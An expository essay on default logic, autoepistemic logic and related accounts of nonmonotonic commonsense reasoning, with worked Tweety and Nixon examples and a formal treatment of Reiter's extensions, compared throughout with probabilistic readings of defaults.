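# Default logic and autoepistemic logic as accounts of commonsense reasoning, compared with probability

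## Conclusions that further information can overturn

Default logic and autoepistemic logic are two formal theories of reasoning in which new information can lead a reasoner to withdraw an earlier conclusion. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, published default logic in 1980. Robert Moore, of SRI International, a research institute in California, published autoepistemic logic between 1983 and 1985; the name means roughly "about one's own knowledge". Both theories came out of artificial intelligence, where researchers wanted programs to draw the everyday conclusions that people draw from incomplete information. Reiter extended ordinary logic with inference rules that apply unless an existing belief blocks them. Moore described an ideal reasoner who draws conclusions from their own beliefs and from what they do not believe. A rival approach uses probability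 and interprets "birds fly" as meaning that a bird very probably flies.

In the standard example, people who hear only that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies. When they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw that conclusion, although they still believe that Tweety is a bird and that birds fly. The first report was true, and their conclusion from it was reasonable.

Philosophers call such inference defeasible, and it extends beyond the bird example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes someone who sees wet streets and infers rain, then remembers that this is the day for street cleaning and that the rooftops are dry. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007) describe a visitor who heads to the campus café because Professor Jones always has an espresso there after lunch, but meets a crowd leaving the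 building after a fire alarm. They consider the original conclusion perfectly rational, since someone with incomplete information can do no better than assume that things are normal. Informally, a default is a generalisation that people apply even though it can have exceptions.

### Consequence and monotonicity

In classical logic, the logic that mathematicians use for "and", "not", "if", "all" and "some", a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. This is because of how consequence is defined. An interpretation fixes what the words of a language refer to, so that each sentence is either true or false. A sentence A is a logical consequence of a set of sentences S, written S ⊨ A, when A is true in every interpretation that makes all of S true. The deductive closure of S, written Th(S), is the set of all its consequences. If S contains "Every penguin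 is a bird" and "Tweety is a penguin", then Th(S) contains both of these, "Tweety is a bird", "Tweety is a bird or a fish", and infinitely many other sentences.

A set of sentences is consistent when at least one interpretation makes all of them true. Every sentence follows from an inconsistent set, because no interpretation makes the whole set true, and so none makes the set true and that sentence false. A sentence B is consistent with S when its negation, ¬B, is not in Th(S).

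A consequence relation is monotonic when adding premises never removes a conclusion, that is, when S ⊆ S′ implies Th(S) ⊆ Th(S′). Classical consequence is monotonic, and the proof takes two lines.

Suppose that S ⊨ A and that S′ contains everything in S. Any interpretation that makes all of S′ true also makes all of S true, and therefore makes A true, so S′ ⊨ A.

The inference about Tweety violates the condition. Let S contain "Tweety is a bird" and some general knowledge, including that penguins do not fly, and let S′ add "Tweety is a penguin". People infer "Tweety flies" from S but not from S′, and a relation that permits this is nonmonotonic.

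A change of mind meets the definition only if new premises prompt it. A mathematician who withdraws a theorem after finding an error in the proof has not reasoned nonmonotonically, because the proof never established the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes retracting a conclusion because of new premises from retracting it after further analysis of the old ones.

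Adding a premise to S can only enlarge Th(S), so it can only shrink the set of sentences consistent with S. For example, "Tweety flies" is consistent with the smaller set above but not with the larger one. If a reasoner draws a conclusion on the condition that it is consistent with his other beliefs, he may have to withdraw it when he acquires new ones. Brewka and colleagues trace the nonmonotonicity of both default logic and autoepistemic logic to this dependence on consistency.

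### Possible worlds and proportions

Modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, adds two operators to the classical language: □ ("box"), read "necessarily", and ◇ ("diamond"), read "possibly". The simplest explanation of them uses a set of possible worlds, each a complete way that things might be. □A is true when A is true at every world in the set, and ◇A is true when A is true at one or more of them. The operators are duals, meaning that each can be defined using the other and negation: ◇A is equivalent to ¬□¬A, and □A to ¬◇¬A.

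In a set of three possible worlds, Tweety is a flying robin in the first, a flightless ostrich in the second, and a flightless penguin in the third. Over this set, "necessarily Tweety is a bird" and "possibly Tweety flies" are true, but "necessarily Tweety flies" is false. If someone then reports that Tweety is not a robin, the first world drops out, so "possibly Tweety flies" becomes false and "necessarily Tweety does not fly" becomes true.

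If the worlds are the interpretations that make all of S true, then S ⊨ A is the same claim as □A, and "B is consistent with S" is the same claim as ◇B. As long as A contains no boxes or diamonds, removing worlds can change □A from false to true and ◇A from true to false, but never the reverse.

Probability measures how much of the set a sentence covers, whereas the box and the diamond indicate only whether it covers all or some. The conditional probability P(B|A) is the probability of B among the cases where A holds, and it equals P(A and B)/P(A) when P(A) is not zero. For example, in an aviary of 100 birds, 95 fly and the other five, four penguins and a sparrow with a broken wing, do not. Then P(flies|bird) is 95/100, or 0.95. P(flies|penguin) is 0/4, or 0, and since every penguin is a bird, P(flies|bird and penguin) is also 0. For a bird that is not a penguin, the probability of flying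 rises to 95/96, or about 0.99.

Learning that Tweety is a penguin thus lowers the probability that Tweety flies from 0.95 to zero, without any change to the underlying statistics. Much of the appeal of probability as an account of defaults is that the definition of conditional probability already provides for revision when new information arrives. However, the result is a number, and getting from 0.95 to the belief that Tweety flies requires a further rule.

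### What "birds fly" can mean

People who say that birds fly may not be stating a proportion. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, argued that even the word "most" has two senses. In "Most voters prefer Carter" (Jimmy Carter was then running for re-election as US president), it means only "the majority of", and they wrote that one would not want to assume that Maureen, a voter, prefers Carter. "Most birds fly" also reports a majority, but it describes a normal or prototypical bird as well, so someone who hears of a bird called Polly is ready to assume that Polly flies unless there is reason to think otherwise. They proposed telling the two senses apart by replacing "most" with "typically", which sounds right in "Typically birds fly" but not in "Typically voters prefer Carter".

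Reiter and Criscuolo intended default logic to represent only prototypical facts, such as "Typically mammals give birth to live young", and said they were not trying to represent statistical facts. They contrasted prototypical facts with "hard" facts, such as "All dogs are mammals". No one has enough hard facts to describe the world completely, and defaults fill some of the gaps with conclusions that are plausible but may be wrong.

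The contrast is less clear than the example suggests, because majorities in American presidential elections tend to be slim, whereas flying birds outnumber flightless ones many times over. A reader who declines to assume anything about Maureen may be reacting to the size of the majority and not to the sense of the word. If nineteen voters in twenty preferred Carter, it would be harder to agree with that reader. "Typically voters prefer Carter" might still sound odd, and that would be better evidence for a separate prototypical sense than the original pair of sentences.

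Marvin Minsky of MIT had already used the idea of a prototype when he proposed that people store knowledge in "frames", structures that hold the expected features of a familiar kind of thing or situation. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, quotes a description of how frames might form a hierarchy, in which the frame for "platypus" inherits the contents of the frame for "mammal" but cancels the part about live birth. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Defaults*, divide general statements more finely, into the statistical ("People living in Quebec speak French"), the normal ("Polar bears are white") and the prototypical ("Owls hunt at night").

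Some defaults do not describe birds, bears or owls at all. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who first proposed logic as the framework for artificial intelligence, suspected that each inventor of a nonmonotonic system had a different application in view. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, listed seven uses:

1. A convention of communication. A speaker mentions it if the bird in question cannot fly, and otherwise need not bring the matter up.
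2. A convention for storing information. The users of a database take certain kinds of fact to be false unless the database implies them.
3. A rule of conjecture. Someone who finds a tool supposes that it works.
4. A policy. A meeting takes place on Wednesday unless somebody decides otherwise.
5. A very streamlined form of probability, for when numbers are unobtainable or inconvenient. Each probability counts as infinitesimally close to zero, infinitesimally close to one, or somewhere in between.
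6. Autoepistemic reasoning, as when a man infers that he has no elder brother from the fact that he knows of none.
7. Commonsense physics and psychology. A moving object carries on in a straight line if nothing interferes, and a hungry person eats unless something prevents it.

Seven seemed to McCarthy too many, and he hoped to condense the list later.

McCarthy used a lawsuit to illustrate how "birds fly" can serve as a convention of communication. A customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top. The customer can refuse to pay, even though he never said that his bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and the customer complains that a top was a waste of money, the judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have mentioned that the bird could not fly. McCarthy pointed out that this convention does not require most birds to fly. If most of the birds for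 which people order cages were flightless, customers would often have to say so, but the convention would not mislead anyone. Read as a statistical claim, "birds fly" would be false of those birds.

The database convention of treating whatever is not listed as false does not rest on a statistical claim either, but it is safe only if the list is complete. Reiter (1978), in *On Reasoning by Default*, gives the example of an airline schedule. A traveller who finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York in the schedule concludes that there is none. The convention spares the airline from listing every pair of cities it does not connect, which would take far more space than the schedule itself. But if the compilers left out a flight from Vancouver to Chicago because they did not know whether Air Canada offered one, a reader would conclude without justification that it did not.

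Default rules that express policies depend even less on statistics. Antoniou, a computer scientist who has written on default logic, gives the example of the presumption of innocence, under which a court assumes that the accused is innocent unless there is evidence to the contrary. It may be right to adopt such a conclusion even when it is not the most probable one, because the alternative could be disastrous. A court would have no reason to drop the presumption if it learned that most defendants in its district were guilty.

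Moore built autoepistemic logic on another kind of default. Brachman and Levesque classify its rationale as familiarity, meaning that if this thing were an exception, you would know it. On this reading, "birds fly" means that the speaker already knows of any bird that cannot fly. Discovering a new flightless bird refutes that claim, but it does not refute "Typically birds fly" and barely changes the statistics.

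Any comparison between logic and probability depends on which of these readings is meant. A proportion is evidence for the statistical reading and, to a lesser degree, the prototypical one, but it has little bearing on what a customer should tell a cage-builder or what a court should presume. An account of defaults as high probabilities could therefore handle "most birds fly" without covering much of what McCarthy listed, and a logic designed for conventions might be a poor guide to what is likely.

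### From Minsky's challenge to Moore's logic

In June 1974, Minsky used monotonicity to object to the whole project of basing commonsense reasoning on logic. He argued that adding axioms to a logical system can only produce more theorems, and that there is no direct way to tell the system which conclusions it should not draw; "We need to represent 'usually'!" His objection was part of a wider dispute between researchers who favoured procedures and those who, with McCarthy, favoured logic. Sandewall (2008), who took part, dates the dispute to about 1970–1975 in his recollections, *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. The logicians' answer came in 1980, in a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on nonmonotonic reasoning. McCarthy contributed circumscription, a method of assuming that the only things with a given property are those that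 the premises require to have it. Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle contributed a "nonmonotonic logic" with an operator for "is consistent". Reiter contributed default logic, which he had circulated the year before as a technical report, *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter 1979). Its abstract describes default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may well modify or reject. Moore thought that peculiarities in McDermott and Doyle's systems showed that the systems did not achieve what the two had intended, and in 1983 he presented a reworking of the idea as a model of an ideally rational agent reasoning about his own beliefs. Because it was hard to prove that belief sets meeting all his conditions existed, *Possible-World Semantics For Autoepistemic Logic* (Moore 1984) supplied a second semantics, based on possible worlds. The journal version of the 1983 paper, *Semantical Considerations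 On Nonmonotonic Logic* (Moore 1985), followed a year later.

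## Why rules with exceptions resist ordinary logic

Minsky repeated his objection to logic in his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, this time using birds as his example. Birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and any other exceptions people think of. In a draft reply, *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), McCarthy conceded that logical deduction alone seemed unable to reproduce what people infer about birds. He still wanted to keep the language of logic, because facts written in it can serve purposes that nobody foresaw and because mathematicians already knew a great deal about how it works.

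The difficulty is that the following four claims cannot all be true:

- From "Tweety is a bird" and their background knowledge, people conclude that Tweety flies.
- When they learn that Tweety is a penguin, they conclude that Tweety does not fly, and their beliefs remain consistent.
- People's conclusions are the logical consequences of their premises.
- Learning that Tweety is a penguin adds a premise and removes none.

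Let B be the background knowledge. If conclusions are logical consequences, then B and Bird(Tweety) entail Flies(Tweety). Classical consequence is monotonic, so they still entail it when Penguin(Tweety) is added. But people who know that Tweety is a penguin conclude ¬Flies(Tweety), so the enlarged set of premises must entail that too, which makes it inconsistent. The argument holds whatever B contains, so no rewording of "birds fly" can avoid it.

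### Two attempts at a rule

The simplest wording is "All birds fly", or ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)), where ∀x means "for every x" and → means "if … then". Suppose B also contains ∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x)) and ∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x)). Adding Penguin(Tweety) gives Bird(Tweety) and therefore Flies(Tweety), but it also gives ¬Flies(Tweety). The four premises are inconsistent, so every sentence follows from them, including sentences unrelated to birds. Without Penguin(Tweety), the three general rules are consistent, but they entail that there are no penguins.

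The obvious repair is to write the exceptions into the rule, with ∧ for "and":

∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) ∧ ¬Ostrich(x) ∧ ¬Injured(x) → Flies(x))

Adding an exception for penguins to the rule that birds fly removes one contradiction, but a newly hatched eagle still causes another. A zoologist could list the flightless species, but birds may also be unable to fly because they are too young, soaked in oil or tied to a perch. McCarthy observed that the first qualification immediately leads to many more, including some that no one has ever heard of. Exceptions that no one has heard of can hardly be part of everyone's common sense, and he did not want the success of artificial intelligence to depend on finding them all. He called this the qualification problem. Exceptions can even have exceptions. McCarthy pointed out that an ostrich might fly if gravity were low enough and the air dense enough.

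Suppose that someone completes the list anyway, with exceptions E₁ to Eₙ. The rule is now true, but it is of little use to a person who knows only that Tweety is a bird. All that follows about Tweety's flying, with ∨ for "or", is

Flies(Tweety) ∨ E₁(Tweety) ∨ … ∨ Eₙ(Tweety).

Flies(Tweety) does not follow, because the premises are also true in an interpretation where Tweety is an injured bird that cannot fly. To derive it, the reasoner has to establish ¬E₁(Tweety), ¬E₂(Tweety) and so on for every listed exception. Brewka and colleagues make the same point about the rule that university professors teach, to which department chairs are an exception. People want to apply the rule to Professor Jones when all they know is that she is a professor, but they usually cannot prove that she is not an exception.

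Fixing one of these failures makes the other worse. Each exception added to the list makes the rule more accurate but gives the reasoner one more thing to disprove.

### Withdrawal as revision of belief

Some defenders of ordinary logic reply that people's conclusions were never supposed to follow logically from their premises. The philosopher David Israel made this objection in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?* (1980), published the same year that default logic appeared. He argued that the motivation for non-monotonic logic rested on confusing proof theory, which studies what can be derived from what, with epistemology, which studies what people should believe.

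Israel's example was modus ponens, the rule that derives q from p and "if p then q". In a passage quoted at length in Loui's *Real Rules of Inference* (1986), he denied that this rule requires anyone who believes the two premises to believe q. That would be "one lousy policy", since a person may have overwhelmingly good reasons for rejecting q. Someone who believes that all birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, and who then sees Tweety fall straight to the ground from a perch, should not conclude that Tweety flies. Modus ponens shows that this person must give up at least one belief, but it does not determine which one.

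Gilbert Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, made a similar distinction in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984). He described reasoning as a procedure for revising beliefs and argued that people are mistaken when they identify it with argument or proof. He noted that the word "logic" is used for both the theory of implication and the theory of reasoning, which he considered quite distinct. He was less sure whether logic has any special role in reasoning, which he called a difficult issue.

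On this view, "Tweety is a bird" never implied "Tweety flies", even before the news that Tweety is a penguin. A person believed that Tweety flew and then stopped believing it. The implication relation did not change, so it does not need to be nonmonotonic.

The remark about modus ponens at first puzzled Loui, because it seems that a theory of rational belief should include whatever can be derived from existing beliefs. But he found a setting in which the remark makes sense. Suppose a reasoner believes whatever has a probability above 0.85. Then p and "if p then q" can each have a probability of 0.9 while q has only 0.8, so the reasoner will believe both premises but not the conclusion.

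Israel and Harman give a convincing account of how people withdraw a belief, but they do less to explain why it was reasonable to adopt it. When someone hears that Tweety is a bird and concludes that Tweety flies, nothing they know implies the conclusion, and no earlier belief needed correcting. A theory of reasoning has to specify which beliefs a body of evidence supports. If C(E) is the set of beliefs that evidence E supports, then, given the usual background knowledge, C({Bird(Tweety)}) contains Flies(Tweety) but C({Bird(Tweety), Penguin(Tweety)}) does not. C is therefore nonmonotonic, whether or not it counts as a logic. Loui describes essentially this comparison, in which one finds what a reasoner may accept on some evidence, does the same for slightly more evidence, and sees which conclusions remain.

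The surviving part of the objection concerns where the content of C should come from. Israel told researchers in artificial intelligence to look to epistemology and the philosophy of science, and Loui thought him "dead right". Loui added that epistemologists could not understand why these researchers thought there were nonmonotonic inferences worth making that induction did not already license. This is a fair challenge to any theory built on consistency. If Tweety is a bird, it is consistent to suppose that Tweety flies, but equally consistent to suppose that Tweety belongs to a duke, which no one would conclude. The conclusion that Tweety flies depends on the default about birds, which needs justification. Induction is the natural place to look for one if "birds fly" is read statistically, but not for a policy such as the presumption of innocence. So there do seem to be nonmonotonic inferences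 worth making that induction does not already license.

One can also deny that people's beliefs remain consistent. Donald Perlis, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, developed an idea of Israel's into an argument that certain requirements on default reasoning lead to inconsistent sets of beliefs. He concluded that commonsense reasoners must above all be able to handle inconsistency. Even if he is right, this does not help classical consequence, under which a reasoner with inconsistent beliefs would have to believe everything.

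### Guarded conclusions

Jane Terry Nutter, a computer scientist at Tulane University, accepted that conclusions should follow logically from premises, but thought people had described the conclusion wrongly. In her view, "Tweety is a bird" implies only that Tweety *presumably* flies, and people need not take that back. In *Default Reasoning Using Monotonic Logic*, Nutter (1983) held that default reasoning looks nonmonotonic only to those who fail to distinguish warranted assertions from warranted assumptions.

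She added an operator p to classical logic, read "presumably" or "there is reason to believe that". "Birds fly" becomes ∀x (Bird(x) → p Flies(x)). All the classical rules remain, and there are two new ones:

- If a rule derives A from some premises, then pA is derivable from the same premises when one or more of them has a p in front.
- From ppA, derive pA.

A conclusion therefore gets a single p, however many guarded premises it was derived from. Nutter considered letting the p's accumulate as a rough measure of uncertainty but decided that the measure would be very poor. A long derivation may use the same guarded premise five or six times without becoming less certain, and five extremely strong generalisations may support a conclusion better than one weak one.

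In Nutter's system, we can derive p Flies(Tweety), read as "presumably Tweety flies", from Bird(Tweety). If we add Penguin(Tweety), we can also derive ¬Flies(Tweety), and p Flies(Tweety) is still derivable. The two do not contradict each other, because there can be reason to believe something false. To allow for this, Nutter let a sentence be only true, only false, or both, and "presumably Tweety flies" can be both when Tweety does not fly.

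A single known penguin also makes every sentence presumable, including that robins are fish. In classical logic, ¬Flies(Tweety) implies Flies(Tweety) → A for any sentence A. Applying modus ponens to this conditional and the guarded premise p Flies(Tweety) then yields pA. Nutter traced her system's apparently paradoxical features to the classical treatment of "if … then". She suggested using relevance logic, which requires the premises of an inference to bear on its conclusion. It therefore permits fewer inferences and might well repair the fault.

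It is harder to say when to act on a guarded conclusion. Suppose a builder has to decide whether a bird cage needs a top. If he knows only that the customer's pet is a bird, "presumably it flies" is a good reason to fit one. After he learns that the pet is a penguin, "presumably it flies" is still derivable but is no longer a reason to act. He needs a further rule, such as "act on 'presumably A' unless ¬A is derivable", and this rule is nonmonotonic because a new premise can make ¬A derivable.

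Nutter acknowledged that if the system derives both pA and p¬A, it offers no help in choosing between them. She agreed with Israel that resolving such conflicts is beyond the scope of logic, and left it to heuristics elsewhere in the program, which might use the conflict as a signal to investigate further. Her proposal has the advantage that a reasoner can always tell which conclusions are assumptions. But decisions to rely on an assumption, and later to stop relying on it, happen outside the logic, and she gives no exact account of them.

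### Abnormality and circumscription

McCarthy's own answer to Minsky was to replace the list of exceptions with a single predicate:

∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Flies(x))

Here Ab(x) means that x is abnormal with respect to flying. Exceptions become separate sentences, such as ∀x (Penguin(x) → Ab(x)), so we can add a new one without rewriting the rule. This solves the problem of the endless list, but we still have to disprove each exception. As McCarthy acknowledged, with deduction alone such a rule amounts to asserting that a bird can fly unless it can't. Adding the premise that abnormal birds are rare would not help, because it does not imply that Tweety is normal.

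Circumscription fills the gap by assuming that as few things are abnormal as the premises allow. If A(Ab, Flies) is the conjunction of the premises, its circumscription is

A(Ab, Flies) ∧ ¬∃Q ∃F [A(Q, F) ∧ Q < Ab],

where ∃ means "there is" and Q < Ab means that everything that is Q is also Ab, but not the other way round. In words, no smaller set of abnormal things would satisfy the premises, even if the set of fliers were different. If the premises are just the rule above and Bird(Tweety), the smallest possible set is empty, so Tweety is normal and flies. If ¬Flies(Tweety) is then added to the premises, the smallest set contains Tweety and nothing else.

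The consequences of the circumscribed formula follow by ordinary, monotonic logic. The formula quantifies over predicates, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logics that allow this have no complete proof procedure. The nonmonotonic step is constructing the formula from the premises. The old formula implies that Tweety flies, so adding ¬Flies(Tweety) to it produces a contradiction. The reasoner has to discard that formula and construct a new one from the enlarged premises. In effect, the old formula contained an extra premise, "nothing else is abnormal", which the news about Tweety removed.

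Someone must also choose which predicates may vary while Ab is minimised, and the result depends on that choice. If Flies is fixed, the abnormal things are the birds that do not fly, and nothing follows about Tweety. If Flies may vary but Penguin, Ostrich and Dead may not, the result in *A Bird Can Fly* is that exactly the penguins, the ostriches and the dead cannot fly. This is sensible, but it brings back the old difficulty that the reasoner must prove Tweety is none of these. McCarthy could let those three vary too, leaving Joe, a known ostrich, as the only exception. Even then, he needed a second nonmonotonic assumption, that different names refer to different things, to conclude that Tweety was not Joe.

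In a later set of axioms, McCarthy found that letting the predicates for birds and for each species all vary went too far, because the way to minimise abnormality was then to have no birds at all. He concluded that an instruction about what to minimise, being nonmonotonic, cannot be an ordinary sentence of the logic, and proposed keeping such instructions in a separate "policy" database. He called this idea somewhat unsatisfactory, but it does define the nonmonotonic step exactly, which neither Israel's objection nor Nutter's operator does.

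The step can therefore come at different points in the reasoning, but any reasoner who ends up believing outright that Tweety flies must take it somewhere. A more cautious reasoner could stop at "Tweety flies or is an exception", or at the statement that 95 per cent of birds fly, which advocates of probability would prefer to a rule without numbers. Neither statement has to be withdrawn when Tweety turns out to be a penguin. But a cage-builder who believed only these things would still have to decide whether to fit a top, and learning that Tweety is a penguin could change his decision.

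## Reiter's default logic

Reiter put the nonmonotonic step into the rules of inference. His default rules let a reasoner derive "Tweety flies" from "Tweety is a bird" and believe it outright, if it is consistent with the reasoner's other beliefs.

Reiter wanted such rules to fill gaps in what people know. One example in his 1978 paper is an airline travel program that assumes a person's home town is Palo Alto if it cannot determine otherwise. The program may have no home town listed for John Doe, but have the information that his employer is in San Jose and that people live in the same town as their employer. It follows that Doe lives in San Jose, so the program cannot assume Palo Alto. The condition on a default therefore concerns everything that follows from the reasoner's information, including what nobody has written down. The conclusion can also be withdrawn later. If a program has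 planned a whole trip from Palo Alto and the traveller turns out to be starting from Los Angeles, it has to replan at least the first leg.

The same paper describes a difficulty with pairs of rules such as "if A cannot be derived, conclude B" and "if B cannot be derived, conclude A". A reasoner who first notices that A is not derivable concludes B, and can then no longer conclude A. A reasoner who first notices that B is not derivable concludes A instead. Reiter called theories that behave like this "clearly unacceptable" and required that the order of derivation make no difference. By 1980 he had dropped this requirement. Default logic allows the same information to support several different sets of beliefs, which he called extensions. According to Reiter and Criscuolo, a fundamental premise of the logic is that any extension is an acceptable set of beliefs about the world.

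### Default theories and extensions

A default theory is a pair (D, W). W is a set of sentences of classical logic, the "hard" facts, and D is a set of default rules of the form

α : Mβ₁, …, Mβₙ / γ.

The formula α is the prerequisite, β₁ to βₙ are the justifications, and γ is the consequent. The rule means "if α is believed and each of β₁, …, βₙ is consistent with what is believed, conclude γ". Most rules have a single justification, and some have no prerequisite, in which case only consistency matters. The rule about birds is

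Bird(x) : M Flies(x) / Flies(x).

The default stands for a family of rules, one for each individual that the theory names. It is a normal default because its justification and consequent are the same formula. The M expresses a kind of possibility, but *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* points out that Reiter built it into the rule. "M Flies(Tweety)" is therefore not a sentence that a reasoner can believe or deny.

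The informal reading does not specify which beliefs a justification has to be consistent with. These must include the conclusions drawn from other default rules as well as the facts in W. Antoniou's *A Tutorial on Default Logics* gives the example of someone who supports the Greens and also belongs to the AAA, the American motorists' association. Greens usually do not like cars, and AAA members usually do. Each conclusion is consistent with the facts, so a reasoner who checked only the facts would draw both and contradict himself. Conclusions from other default rules also count when checking whether a prerequisite holds. Suppose friends of friends are usually friends, and Tom is friends with Bob, Bob with Sally, and Sally with Tina. Concluding that Tom is friends with Tina then depends on first concluding that he is friends with Sally.

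So both tests refer to the set E of everything the reasoner ends up believing. Brewka and colleagues say that E should contain W, be deductively closed, and be closed under the default rules. The last condition means that if a rule's prerequisite is in E and its justifications are consistent with E, its consequent is in E too.

These requirements still allow unsupported beliefs. Suppose that W contains only Bird(Tweety) and D contains only the rule about birds. The set Th({Bird(Tweety), ¬Flies(Tweety)}) meets all three requirements, because the belief that Tweety does not fly blocks the rule. Requiring the set to be minimal does not exclude it. If we remove ¬Flies(Tweety), the rule applies and adds Flies(Tweety), which was not in the original set, so no smaller subset meets the requirements. Antoniou illustrates the problem with a rule that Australians usually drink beer. Minimality would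 permit the argument that Australians usually drink beer, this person is an Australian, and therefore she does not drink beer.

What is missing is groundedness, the requirement that the premises support every belief. Reiter secured it with an operator Γ, which takes any set of sentences S and returns another set. Γ(S) is the smallest set U such that:

1. W ⊆ U.
2. Th(U) = U.
3. If α : Mβ₁, …, Mβₙ / γ is in D, α is in U, and none of ¬β₁, …, ¬βₙ is in Th(S), then γ is in U.

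An extension of (D, W) is a set E such that E = Γ(E), which mathematicians call a fixed point of Γ.

Condition 3 requires the prerequisite to be in U, which the reasoner is still building up, and the justifications to be consistent with S, which he has chosen in advance. He can therefore start by crossing out every default rule with a justification that S contradicts. Each remaining rule becomes an ordinary inference rule, "from α, derive γ". Γ(S) is then everything he can derive from W using classical logic and these rules. A smallest set meeting the three conditions always exists, because the intersection of all the sets that meet them also meets them.

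S is in effect a guess about what the reasoner will finally believe, and Γ(S) is what he can justify if he relies on that guess. In an extension the two are equal, so he has no unsupported beliefs and believes everything he can justify. The set that contains ¬Flies(Tweety) without support is therefore not an extension. It contradicts the justification of the rule about birds, so the reasoner crosses out that rule and can derive only the consequences of Bird(Tweety), which do not include ¬Flies(Tweety).

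Enlarging the guess S can only block more default rules, so if S ⊆ S′, then Γ(S′) ⊆ Γ(S). Therefore, no extension is a proper subset of another. If E and F are extensions and E ⊆ F, then F = Γ(F) ⊆ Γ(E) = E, so E = F.

### Checking a guess in stages

Reiter also gave an equivalent definition that builds an extension step by step. For a given set E, let

E₀ = W,

Eᵢ₊₁ = Th(Eᵢ) ∪ {γ : D contains a rule α : Mβ₁, …, Mβₙ / γ with α in Th(Eᵢ) and each βⱼ consistent with E}.

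Then E is an extension exactly when it is the union of E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on.

This definition starts from the facts and adds conclusions in stages, but it is not an algorithm, because each stage tests the justifications against the finished set E. To find out whether a rule applies at the first stage, the reasoner has to know what all the later stages will add. Testing against Eᵢ, the beliefs held so far, would make it a real procedure but give wrong results. In the Green motorist example, neither rule's justification conflicts with the facts at the start, so both rules would apply at once and produce a contradiction.

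The stages let us check a guessed extension, and there are often few guesses to check. Reiter proved that every extension is the deductive closure of W together with the consequents of some of the default rules, so a theory with n rules has at most 2ⁿ candidates.

For Tweety, let W contain Bird(Tweety), ∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x)) and ∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x)). There is one default rule that matters, so there are two candidates:

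- Th(W), where the reasoner does not use the rule. Flies(Tweety) is consistent with this set and Bird(Tweety) is in it, so the rule applies at the first stage and adds Flies(Tweety). The stages yield more than the guess, so this is not an extension.
- Th(W ∪ {Flies(Tweety)}), where he does use it. Flies(Tweety) is again consistent with the guess, so the stages add it and then nothing further. The result equals the guess, so this is the only extension.

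The extension also contains ¬Penguin(Tweety), since no penguin flies. The default fills that gap as well, although the rule does not mention penguins.

Adding Penguin(Tweety) to W gives a new set, W′. The candidates are Th(W′), which contains ¬Flies(Tweety), and Th(W′ ∪ {Flies(Tweety)}), which is inconsistent and so contains every sentence. Both contain ¬Flies(Tweety), so with either guess the reasoner crosses out the rule and the stages produce Th(W′). This matches only the first candidate, so the only extension is Th(W′), in which Tweety is a penguin and does not fly.

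The new fact therefore removes Flies(Tweety) without changing the rule about birds or causing a contradiction. The reasoner could first conclude that Tweety flies without disproving each exception, because the default required only that there be no proof that Tweety does not fly.

### A theory with no extension

Let W be empty, and let the only default rule be

: Mp / ¬p.

The rule has no prerequisite, and it allows the conclusion ¬p whenever p is consistent with the reasoner's beliefs. The candidates for an extension are Th(∅), which contains only logical truths, and Th({¬p}). If the reasoner guesses Th(∅), the rule applies because p is consistent with that set, and the result is Th({¬p}). If the reasoner guesses Th({¬p}), the rule does not apply because p is inconsistent with that set, and the result is Th(∅). Neither guess yields itself, so there is no extension.

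Etherington (1983), in *Formalizing Non-Monotonic Reasoning Systems*, calls such theories incoherent because they support no reasonable set of beliefs. In this theory, applying the rule refutes its justification, but not applying it leaves the justification intact, so the rule must be applied.

Nobody would write this rule on purpose, but if we add it to the theory about Tweety, that theory has no extension either. Any extension would have to contain ¬p or lack it, and the rule excludes both options, as before. A faulty rule about p therefore leaves the reasoner with no acceptable set of beliefs about birds. A single contradiction ruins a classical theory in a similar way, but here W is consistent.

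### Nixon the Quaker and Republican

In other theories the rules conflict with each other, and there are too many extensions. Reiter and Criscuolo considered the defaults "Typically Quakers are pacifists" and "Typically Republicans are not pacifists" and a man called John who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Later writers replaced John with Richard Nixon, the Republican president of the United States from 1969 to 1974, who came from a Quaker family. The facts are Quaker(Nixon) and Republican(Nixon), and the rules are

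Quaker(x) : M Pacifist(x) / Pacifist(x)

Republican(x) : M ¬Pacifist(x) / ¬Pacifist(x).

With two rules there are four candidates. If P is short for Pacifist(Nixon), the calculation is as follows.

| Guess S | Rules that survive | Γ(S) | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Th(W) | both | every sentence | no |
| Th(W ∪ {P}) | the Quaker rule | Th(W ∪ {P}) | yes |
| Th(W ∪ {¬P}) | the Republican rule | Th(W ∪ {¬P}) | yes |
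| every sentence | neither | Th(W) | no |

Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. Suspending judgement, the guess in the top row, is not an extension because both rules can still be applied.

There are two usual ways to draw conclusions from a theory with several extensions. A sentence is a credulous consequence of the theory if it is in at least one extension, and a sceptical consequence if it is in all of them. Here P and ¬P are both credulous consequences, and neither is a sceptical one. The set of all credulous consequences is therefore inconsistent, so nobody could consistently believe all of it. For this reason Etherington requires a reasoning system to draw all its conclusions from a single extension. A credulous reasoner picks one extension and keeps to it, so two such reasoners with the same information may disagree about whether Nixon is a pacifist.

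The appropriate consequence relation depends on the task. Brewka and colleagues note that in diagnosis and planning the extensions are interesting in themselves, because each represents a different solution. In planning, one working solution is enough. But someone making a decision that depends on whether Nixon is a pacifist would presumably want a conclusion that does not depend on an arbitrary choice of extension.

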